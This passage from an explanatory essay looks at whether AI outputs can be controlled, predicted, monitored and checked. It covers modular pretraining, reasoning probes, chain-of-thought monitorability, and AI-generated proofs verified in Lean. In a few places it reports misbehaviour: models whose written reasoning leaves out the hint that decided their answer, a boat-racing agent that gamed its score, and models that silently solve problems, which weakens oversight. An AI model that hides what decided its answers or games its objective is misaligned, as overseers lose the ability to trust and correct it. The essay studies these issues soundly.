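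In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues applied the idea to language models with up to 5 billion weights. They wanted to give trusted users a model that knows virology, for example, and everyone else the same model without that knowledge. Their network has a large core and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In one experiment, the virology module learned from every batch of virology texts, while the core learned from about half of them. Developers can switch the module off when they run the model.

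The researchers measure what is left by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A model that predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training scores 0.6. In a test with children's stories, topics whose modules were on scored 0.95 on average. General stories scored 0.94, a loss equivalent to about 6% of training. One topic scored 0.61 with its module switched off. A separate model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65, which suggests that much of what remained was general knowledge of language.

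The method also worked when some labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the score for switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained after removing the labelled texts. They think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the network learns from similar unlabelled texts.

Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one result at 5 billion weights did not fit the pattern of the others. They also do not know whether later fine-tuning would undo the separation. Where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap heavily, a clean separation may be impossible by any method. Most importantly for the form of the solution, the developers choose which weights hold the knowledge of virology but do not constrain how those weights represent it.

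### Steering activity and selecting data

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) describes a method that blocks concepts instead of weights. The researchers looked for directions in a model's internal activity that represented something unwanted, and removed the activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn its task without them. When they fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion weights on insecure code this way, the models gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as after ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss on the programming task. The method excludes one kind of solution, but someone first has to find the concept and recognise it as unwanted.

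In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) steered training by changing only the data. They used the bracket task, in which small models can fit every training example either by counting brackets or by checking that the brackets are properly nested.

Their method depends on how much slack each solution has. Take a network with one weight, w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², it stays below 0.01 for any w between −0.1 and 0.1. Halving the limit to 0.005 makes this range about 1.41 times narrower. If the loss is w⁴, halving the limit makes the range only 1.19 times narrower. The local learning coefficient, λ, expresses this as a number:

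λ = −log₂(size of the region at half the limit / size of the region at the full limit)

The formula applies as the limit approaches zero. It gives λ = ½ for w² and λ = ¼ for w⁴. When two solutions have the same loss, the theory predicts that training will favour the one with lower λ, because more weight settings come close to it. The theory was developed for an idealised kind of learning, and its application to gradient descent is still a hypothesis.

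Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected λ for each rule. Strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for the nesting rule but hardly at all for the counting rule. Other strings, with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, seemed likely to do the reverse. The researchers added strings of one kind or the other and trained 100 new models on each version of the data. They then tested the models on strings for which the nesting rule scores 100% and the counting rule scores 0%.

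| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. The push towards nesting was weaker. The strings added for it were meant to raise λ for counting, but they lowered λ for both rules, and more for nesting.

The experiment shows that data can influence which method a model learns even when every example fits both. But the researchers knew both rules in advance and measured 30 models that had already learned one or the other. A developer who knows both rules and wants a model to learn nesting could more simply add strings such as ")(" to the data and label them as wrong.

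Wang and Murfet also used the approach on a language model with 3 million weights, the largest they tried. When they left repeated phrases out of the loss, the model almost entirely failed to form the attention heads that continue such phrases. Counting the phrases four times made the heads appear sooner. Leaving the phrases out also changed how the model responded to numbers and word endings, so the intervention was not completely precise. The measurements take a lot of computing, so the method is hard to apply to larger models.

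### Supplying a pattern that people already know

Baherwani and colleagues went further and gave a network part of the solution. An attention head assigns a score to each earlier position in a sequence and draws mainly on the positions with high scores. The researchers raised the scores of the positions that mattered:

score(new) = score + c × A

A is 1 for a position that matters and 0 for any other, and c sets the strength of the push.

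In one task, the network reads 16 random bits, each 0 or 1, and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on its own fixed set of eight input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of those eight are 1. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16. A set with only one wrong bit predicts the result no better than a coin toss, so the network gets little sign that it is close. It made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without help, but learned the task in under 1,000 with the correct pattern added to its scores.

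The experimenters could supply the pattern because they had used it to generate the data. Anyone else who knew the pattern could write a short program for the task and would not need a network.

Their other experiment is closer to a situation where such help would be useful. Each cell in a row repeatedly changes colour, depending on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. The network has to work out from earlier rows which of 256 rules is in force. With 512 cells in a row, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the scores of the neighbouring cells, it began to learn almost at once. This change directed the network to the relevant cells but did not give it the rule. A scientist might likewise know that only nearby cells affect one another without knowing how.

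Baherwani and colleagues also tried changes that did not require knowing the pattern. Adding attention heads helped with both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. The MLP-Mixer architecture learned a version of the bit task about ten times faster than the standard architecture, but it did worse on the cell task. A designer who does not know what pattern a problem needs therefore cannot be sure which architecture will suit it.

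People can require an unknown solution to have a certain property, such as using few connections or not using a particular concept, but training still determines which solution with that property the network learns. To get a particular solution, they need a description of it or a test that distinguishes it from the others. With such a test, they can train many networks and keep one that passes. But if they do not know the alternatives, they may not know what to test for.

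Training a network to have a chosen property can be hard even when the property is easy to describe. Biderman and colleagues rank designing such training as harder than predicting the outcome of a run or correcting one that is going wrong. Their example is an image generator that should show women in each profession in the proportions found in employment statistics. Using training pictures with those proportions is not enough, and no existing training method produces the desired result.

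## Whether an answer can be known before it is worked out

People can learn a trained network's answer to any given input by running it. A developer can run a copy first and read the output before anyone acts on it, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different output. The harder question is whether anyone can know an answer without doing the computation, or at least before the network has finished it.

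Several well-known arguments seem to show that nobody can. Each proves something, but usually less than the people who cite it suppose.

### Computations too long to survey

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Applied to a network, his argument runs as follows:

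1. To know a computation fully, a person must know every step that matters to its result.
2. A large computation has more such steps than a human being can go through.
3. So no human being can know it fully.

The second premise is hard to dispute. A language model that uses all of its 100 billion weights performs about 100 billion multiplications for each token. A person checking one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than 3,000 years to check those for a single token.

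The first premise is less simple than it looks, because the steps that matter depend on what the person wants to know. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, and few people could work them out by hand. But anyone can know the last digit without the rest, because the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 4, 2^1000 ends in 6.

Opacity in Humphreys's sense is also different from unpredictability. Anyone can follow every step of the logistic map, yet a small error in the starting value ruins the forecast. Most people do not know how a pocket calculator finds a square root, but they can predict that the square root of 10 will be a little over 3. Humphreys's argument proves that people cannot check a network's working line by line, but not that they cannot anticipate the result. People cannot check training line by line either, which contributes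 to learning opacity.

### Processes without a shortcut

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that for some processes, no calculation can reach the result in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. He also argues that any forecaster, whether a person or a machine, has to calculate, so nobody can know the outcome of such a process much sooner than by running it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility and thinks it is common in nature and in computing.

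His standard examples are cellular automata, the rows of cells with 256 possible rules that Baherwani and colleagues also used. Each cell is either 0 or 1. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise 0. If the first row contains a single 1, the pattern that grows from it is symmetrical, so the two neighbours of the middle cell are always equal and the middle cell is 0 in every row after the first. We can therefore know its value in the billionth row without computing the rows in between.

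Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 when it and its neighbours are 100, 011, 010 or 001. From the same start, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. Wolfram knew of no shortcut for finding the nth value, but the claim that his best-known example has none was still a conjecture in 2019, when he offered a prize for settling whether the calculation takes at least about n steps.

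The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only a summary of each block, and looked for a simple rule that the summaries followed. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules, including a rule that can carry out any computation. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30.

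One of their examples is simple enough to check by hand. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001. The rows look irregular, but trying the possibilities shows that three 1s side by side can come only from five 1s side by side in the row before, and those only from seven. So a run of three 1s exists after 100 steps only if the first row contained a run of 203. This practically never happens in a random first row of any ordinary length, so a forecaster can rule out such runs without computing the rows, but still cannot tell which individual cells will be 1.

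Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that the broad behaviour of a process can be predictable even when its details are irreducible. However, they could choose which broad features to predict, whereas a patient who wants to know whether a tumour is malignant needs an answer to that specific question. Nobody has yet shown that neural networks in practical use are irreducible. Developers routinely train a small network to imitate a large one, and the small network often gives the same answers with much less computation, which makes it an approximate shortcut.

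### What can be proved about a finite network

People who think that AI is unpredictable in principle sometimes appeal to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The same trick works against forecasting:

1. Suppose a forecaster could predict the yes-or-no output of any program, always correctly and in less time than the program itself takes.
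2. Someone could then write a program that runs the forecaster on itself and outputs the opposite of the forecast.
3. This program finishes just after the forecast, which is therefore quick enough, but wrong.
4. So there is no such forecaster.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a forecaster that works on every program. The program in step 2 is designed to make the forecaster fail, unlike a network that reads X-rays. A forecaster that worked on X-ray networks but failed on such contrived programs would not contradict Turing's work.

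The halting problem concerns programs that might run forever, but a network with a fixed number of layers always stops after a fixed number of steps. Because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, the network also has a finite number of possible inputs. Any question about its outputs, such as whether it ever labels a stop sign as a speed limit, is therefore decidable, because a computer could settle it by trying every input. The same is true of a language model if its developers limit the length of the text. This argument does not cover an AI agent with no limit on its time or memory.

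A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. There are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of only 28 by 28 pixels, far too many to try. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any permitted input to a network of ReLU neurons leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. If someone supplies such an input, running the network quickly confirms it, but every known method of finding one, or of proving that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

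Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input along, or off, returning zero. Once someone fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that avoids checking most of these combinations and tried it on networks of this size that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The program proved several safety properties and found a counterexample to another. Some checks took hours, and others ran out of time.

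NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify, and later tools can handle larger networks. Someone also has to write down the property first, which is difficult for a requirement such as giving good advice. The complexity results limit what people can guarantee in advance about all of a network's answers. None of this applies to a single answer, which people can get quickly by running the network once.

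### Predicting a better player

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot foresee what much more intelligent minds would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, developed the point with examples from chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) and other essays. Anyone who could predict a better player's move in every position could make the same moves and play just as well. So a weaker player cannot predict them all.

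A person who can't predict a strong chess player's moves can still predict who will win. Yudkowsky imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, then often considered the best player in history, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win.

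The argument is valid, but its conclusion is about predicting *every* move. A beginner can foresee many of Kasparov's moves, for example when there is only one legal reply to a check. The argument doesn't establish how often the other moves will surprise the beginner. It also doesn't cover people with a computer. Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict all its moves by running the copy, and can also play as well as the program by using the copy's moves.

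The usual illustration is a move in the board game go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever make that kind of move. One commentator at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and the match, four games to one.

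AlphaGo used two networks to search through possible continuations. One, trained on human games, estimated how likely each move was, and the other estimated who would win. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* (2016) that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. An engineer who had looked up that estimate beforehand would therefore have expected a different move. AlphaGo worked out its choice by searching.

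The match supports the other half of Yudkowsky's argument less well. Before the match, Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, and many professionals also thought he would win. They would have needed to know that AlphaGo was stronger to predict its victory, and they learned that only from the match. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move of his own, AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won.

Predicting a system's success also requires knowing its goal. In Go, the rules define that goal. In CoastRunners, OpenAI could have predicted a high score, but not the circling that produced it. If people are wrong about the goal, confidence in the system's ability makes their forecast worse.

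### Reading an answer before the model writes it

None of these arguments rules out learning an answer early by looking inside the network while it works. Anthropic's researchers did this on a small scale with Claude's rhyme on "rabbit". In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically on two large models that reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

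They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. The harder one, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that often take several steps. At each point in a model's reasoning, the researchers tried to predict its final choice in three ways:

- A probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, read the model's internal activity over all the text so far.
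- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the first model had settled on, or reported that it could not tell.

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader could name the choice only much later. On the harder questions, all three started at about the level of guessing and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near 0 means the answer became readable from the text at the same pace as from the model's internals.

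| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers call the written reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the model keeps writing out deliberation after its answer is in effect settled. For GPT-OSS, part of the gap remained on the harder questions, so difficulty does not fully explain it.

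The researchers also tried stopping each model once the probe's confidence was high enough. This cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. In Wolfram's terms, most of the writing on the easier questions was reducible.

The probe could predict larger models' answers earlier in their reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, it quickly reached high accuracy on the easier set. For a version with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Presumably the larger model already has many of these facts stored in its weights, while the smaller one has to construct the answer as it reasons.

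Passages in which a model went back on a step or suddenly realised something appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also found large shifts in the model's confidence. A reader can therefore take such a passage as a sign of real uncertainty somewhere in the response. But the researchers did not consistently find the shift at the same point as the passage, so the reader can't tell from it where the uncertainty was resolved.

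A probe of this kind has to be trained on known options. It can indicate that the model will choose C, but it could not have produced move 37 or the text of a proof. Building one requires access to the model's internals, and simpler probes that read the activity at a single token did little better than guessing. Even a successful probe reads the model after it has processed the question and done part of the work. People can still learn the answer before the model writes it, and on easy questions this can be much earlier.

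### Forecasting how firm an answer is

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model may want to know whether the model would repeat it and which symptoms it depended on. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (June 2026), Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland trained networks to forecast both from a single finished run, consisting of the question, the written reasoning and the answer.

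To create the training data, the researchers ran a model ten times on each question and counted how often the answers agreed. They then removed one part of the question at a time, ran the model ten more times on each shortened version, and recorded how much less often it gave the original answer. They trained the forecaster, a copy of the model with an added output stage, to predict these figures. The questions came from mathematical word problems, factual claims about Wikipedia content and logic puzzles.

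They compared the forecaster with two leading language models that read the same runs and made their own predictions. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, which they tested on the factual claims and logic puzzles, the rank correlations with the true figures were:

| Who made the forecast | Same answer on a new run | Effect of removing part of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
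| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The trained forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that the two readers, Claude and GPT-5.4, needed. A third reader, OLMo-3-7B-Think, read its own reasoning and did considerably worse than both, so producing a text does not make a model good at interpreting it.

Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning contains information about a model's future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their comparisons support this for only one of the two tasks. With OLMo, leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316 for predicting new runs, but only from 0.723 to 0.714 for predicting the effect of removing part of the question. In the second task, the forecaster apparently got most of its information from the question and the answer.

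Forecasters trained on the question alone had correlations of 0.348 for new runs and 0.567 for the effect of removing a part. These correlations are modest, but the forecasts can be made before the model has written a word. Some questions evidently lead to stable answers and others do not, and a network can learn to tell them apart. It predicts only how stable an answer is likely to be, not the answer itself.

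The forecasters adapted poorly to unfamiliar kinds of question. When the researchers trained one on two of the three kinds and tried it on the third, the correlation for new runs was between 0.005 and 0.242. Further training on the new kind raised it to between 0.193 and 0.539. Both models were also small by current standards. A hospital that wanted such forecasts would need a forecaster trained on its own model and kind of case, which would require many extra runs.

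### What visible reasoning tells a reader

Most people who use a language model have neither a probe nor a forecaster, but many can read the reasoning it writes before its answer. There is good reason to expect this text to be informative. An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before writing the next token. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers provide, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, which then becomes part of its input.

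Someone reading a model's reasoning on a long problem can see which approach it has taken, what it has ruled out and where it is stuck, sometimes pages before the conclusion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The experiment by Boppana and colleagues also suggests that the reasoning is informative, at least for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder questions, where the text revealed the coming answer about as fast as the model's internals did.

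A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader by arguing for an answer without mentioning what decided it. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

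A model's written reasoning can contain steps that the model does not use. Levy and colleagues review experiments in which researchers altered the written reasoning and the final answer often stayed the same, which suggests that the model had not derived its answer from that text. In other experiments, models reached correct answers after reasoning that was incomprehensible to people.

These findings are more compatible than they first seem. A model can take a hint or recall a fact without writing anything down because doing so needs few steps, so its written reasoning may differ from what happened inside it. It is less able to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. Visible reasoning is probably most trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without it, which the reader has to judge. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from many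 organisations, calls the opportunity to read such reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

### Solving more without writing it down

Models need written reasoning for a shrinking range of problems. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models solve more problems without written reasoning when the base model, before later stages of training, has lower perplexity. Some architecture changes have the same effect. The researchers expect people to learn less from the reasoning of more intelligent models.

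Perplexity is another way of expressing average loss, which scaling laws predict very well. Developers can therefore predict quite confidently that visible reasoning will become less informative.

The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network passes its input through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps in sequence before it writes the next token. If the reports are correct, Astra would have less need to write its steps down.

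The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, published similar findings on December 2, 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* states that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), states that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

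AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. As the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and the model needs far less time.

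A separate test gives a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The post gives AISI's figure for mathematics as 30 minutes instead of 40, but with either figure, Astra's time horizon is several times longer than those of the earlier models.

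Astra did much better than its predecessors on puzzles, chains of look-ups and other tasks with many successive steps, which models previously had to work through in writing. The researchers had not expected this so soon. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance, and a reader can then learn from it. Forty minutes is also short compared with the projects people now use AI agents for, which can take a skilled person a day or more. On those projects, a model without some other form of memory still has to write down a great deal. For shorter problems, people may increasingly have only the answer to examine, and they can check it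 directly in some fields, such as mathematics, but not in others.

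## Answers that can be checked before they are understood

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone tries to split 8,633 into two smaller factors by dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first that works is the 24th prime, 89, which gives 8,633 = 89 × 97. Anyone can then confirm the answer with one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number makes such a search roughly ten times longer, but the multiplication only slightly longer.

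Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,633 but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that 8,633 is 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). A person who notices this doesn't need to search for the factors, and can see by the same reasoning that 8,645, or 93² − 2², is 91 × 95.

An answer is correct if it meets the requirement, even if nobody knows that it does. It is checked if someone has confirmed it by a reliable method, and understood if someone can explain it. When a check is as reliable as multiplication, people don't have to trust the source of the answer. They can confirm proposed factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, even if the factors came from a network that nobody understands.

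*Even more on AI and math*, a post on the blog AI Fails, points out that before computers, a proof usually gave mathematicians both certainty and insight, because the best way to make sure of a result was to understand why it held. The computer-aided proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, gave them certainty without insight, and this made many of them uncomfortable.

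Finding a proof used to take longer than checking or understanding it. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated that Hao Huang's 2019 proof of a conjecture about yes-or-no functions was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to fully grasp. With many of the proofs that AI produced in 2026, people could check the result within days but needed much longer to understand it.

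### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close together always go to different places. The conjecture is that points far apart then do too. This is easy to prove when the list has only one number, because a polynomial with a constant, nonzero slope is a straight line and never takes the same value twice.

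On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on the social network X that the conjecture was false. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) recounts, he had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. It turns three numbers x, y and z into three new ones:

first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

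third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation confirms that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, and the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. People also confirmed the result with proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement.

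A day later, the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why the map had been so hard to find. The determinant is constant only if more than a thousand of its coefficients cancel out at once, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

By then, mathematicians had already worked out a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote with less specialised machinery. It begins with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, multiplying z − 1 by (z − 2)(z − 3) gives a cubic polynomial with the roots 1, 2 and 3. Two other pairs have the same product, because z − 2 or z − 3 could have been the linear factor instead. But someone who knows that the root of the linear factor was close to 1 can recover the whole pair from the product.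 Different pairs can therefore have the same product, but not if they are close together. The conjecture ruled out this combination.

The rest of the construction restricts the pairs so that three freely chosen numbers describe each pair. The three points in the check above correspond to the three ways of splitting one cubic. Tao could confirm by calculation that the restriction works, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why. Within a day, mathematicians understood most of the counterexample, and the one remaining gap did not affect the check.

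### Proofs that people worked through afterwards

One multiplication can show that 8,633 is not prime, but showing that 8,641 is prime requires ruling out 24 possible prime factors or finding an argument that covers them all. Theorems about every possible case need an argument of this kind, and checking one takes more than a few lines of arithmetic.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the value when someone flips that bit, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

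f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has substantial influence, however many bits there are. Under their conjecture, the minimum for that influence depends only on how much the polynomial varies and on its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term.

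They had shown that if influential bits always exist, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer. The chance that a quantum computer will answer "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer could therefore estimate that chance by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, until the rest hardly matter.

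PSI (Physical Superintelligence), a start-up, ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system, which produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Lean accepted the proof. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read it and found that it drew on several existing lines of work. They had published an exposition by November 8, less than three months after they first read the proof. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks by then but did not yet understand it, as he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had certified it and these experts had understood it.

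Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) did this work themselves for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables needed to join a group of towns. Their paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either used random choices or were very slightly slower, and the problem had been open for decades.

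Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers' account of how they worked. The main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with minimal human intellectual intervention. The researchers first verified the ideas carefully. Trying the method on many networks would not have been enough, since a method can work on a million networks and fail on the next. They then simplified and clarified the ideas so that other people could follow them.

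### What a proof checker guarantees

A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author.

The guarantee covers only the theorem as written, so people still have to check that it is the one they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a number n can be split into smaller factors, but asks only for whole numbers a and b with a × b = n. A checker will accept a = 1 and b = n, even if n is prime. The proof is valid, but the statement left out the condition that neither factor may be 1. OpenAI made the same mistake with its boat-racing program, whose score did not require the boat to finish the race.

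PSI acknowledges this limit in its published files. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), PSI leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. Lean also did not check the accompanying article, and one of the theorems relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised.

Checking the statement is easiest when people wrote it down before anyone had a proof. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to read it.

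The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so the result did not depend on any one of them being free of errors. One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

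According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. His work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages.

Other proofs are just as hard to follow. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had understood it or almost any of the other proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction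 achieved, and it put together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. AI may therefore speed up the work of understanding proofs as well as add to it.

The model's own account of its reasoning may not help much. Another OpenAI proof extends earlier work by Henry Yuen, who presumed in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof was correct, partly because of a Lean formalisation. OpenAI had also supplied a document on the model's reasoning, but Yuen found it opaque because it went straight from stating the problem to the key idea.

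In late November, Aaronson thought understanding the new solutions might take years. He also wrote, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. This is reasonable given how the companies' earlier proofs turned out, but that record is a weaker reason for confidence than checking the proof itself.

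People can also overlook a potentially important part of a model's proof. On November 24, OpenAI published a proof about how fast computers can multiply square tables of numbers. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step in the proof may settle another question, open since the early 1970s. By their analysis, the step shows that the number of components in a circuit for finding duplicates in a list must grow faster than the list, but other specialists still have to confirm this. OpenAI had not mentioned this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it. The Lean formalisation did not fully cover it either, because people check the statements they already know they want to verify.

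### Designs that have to be tested

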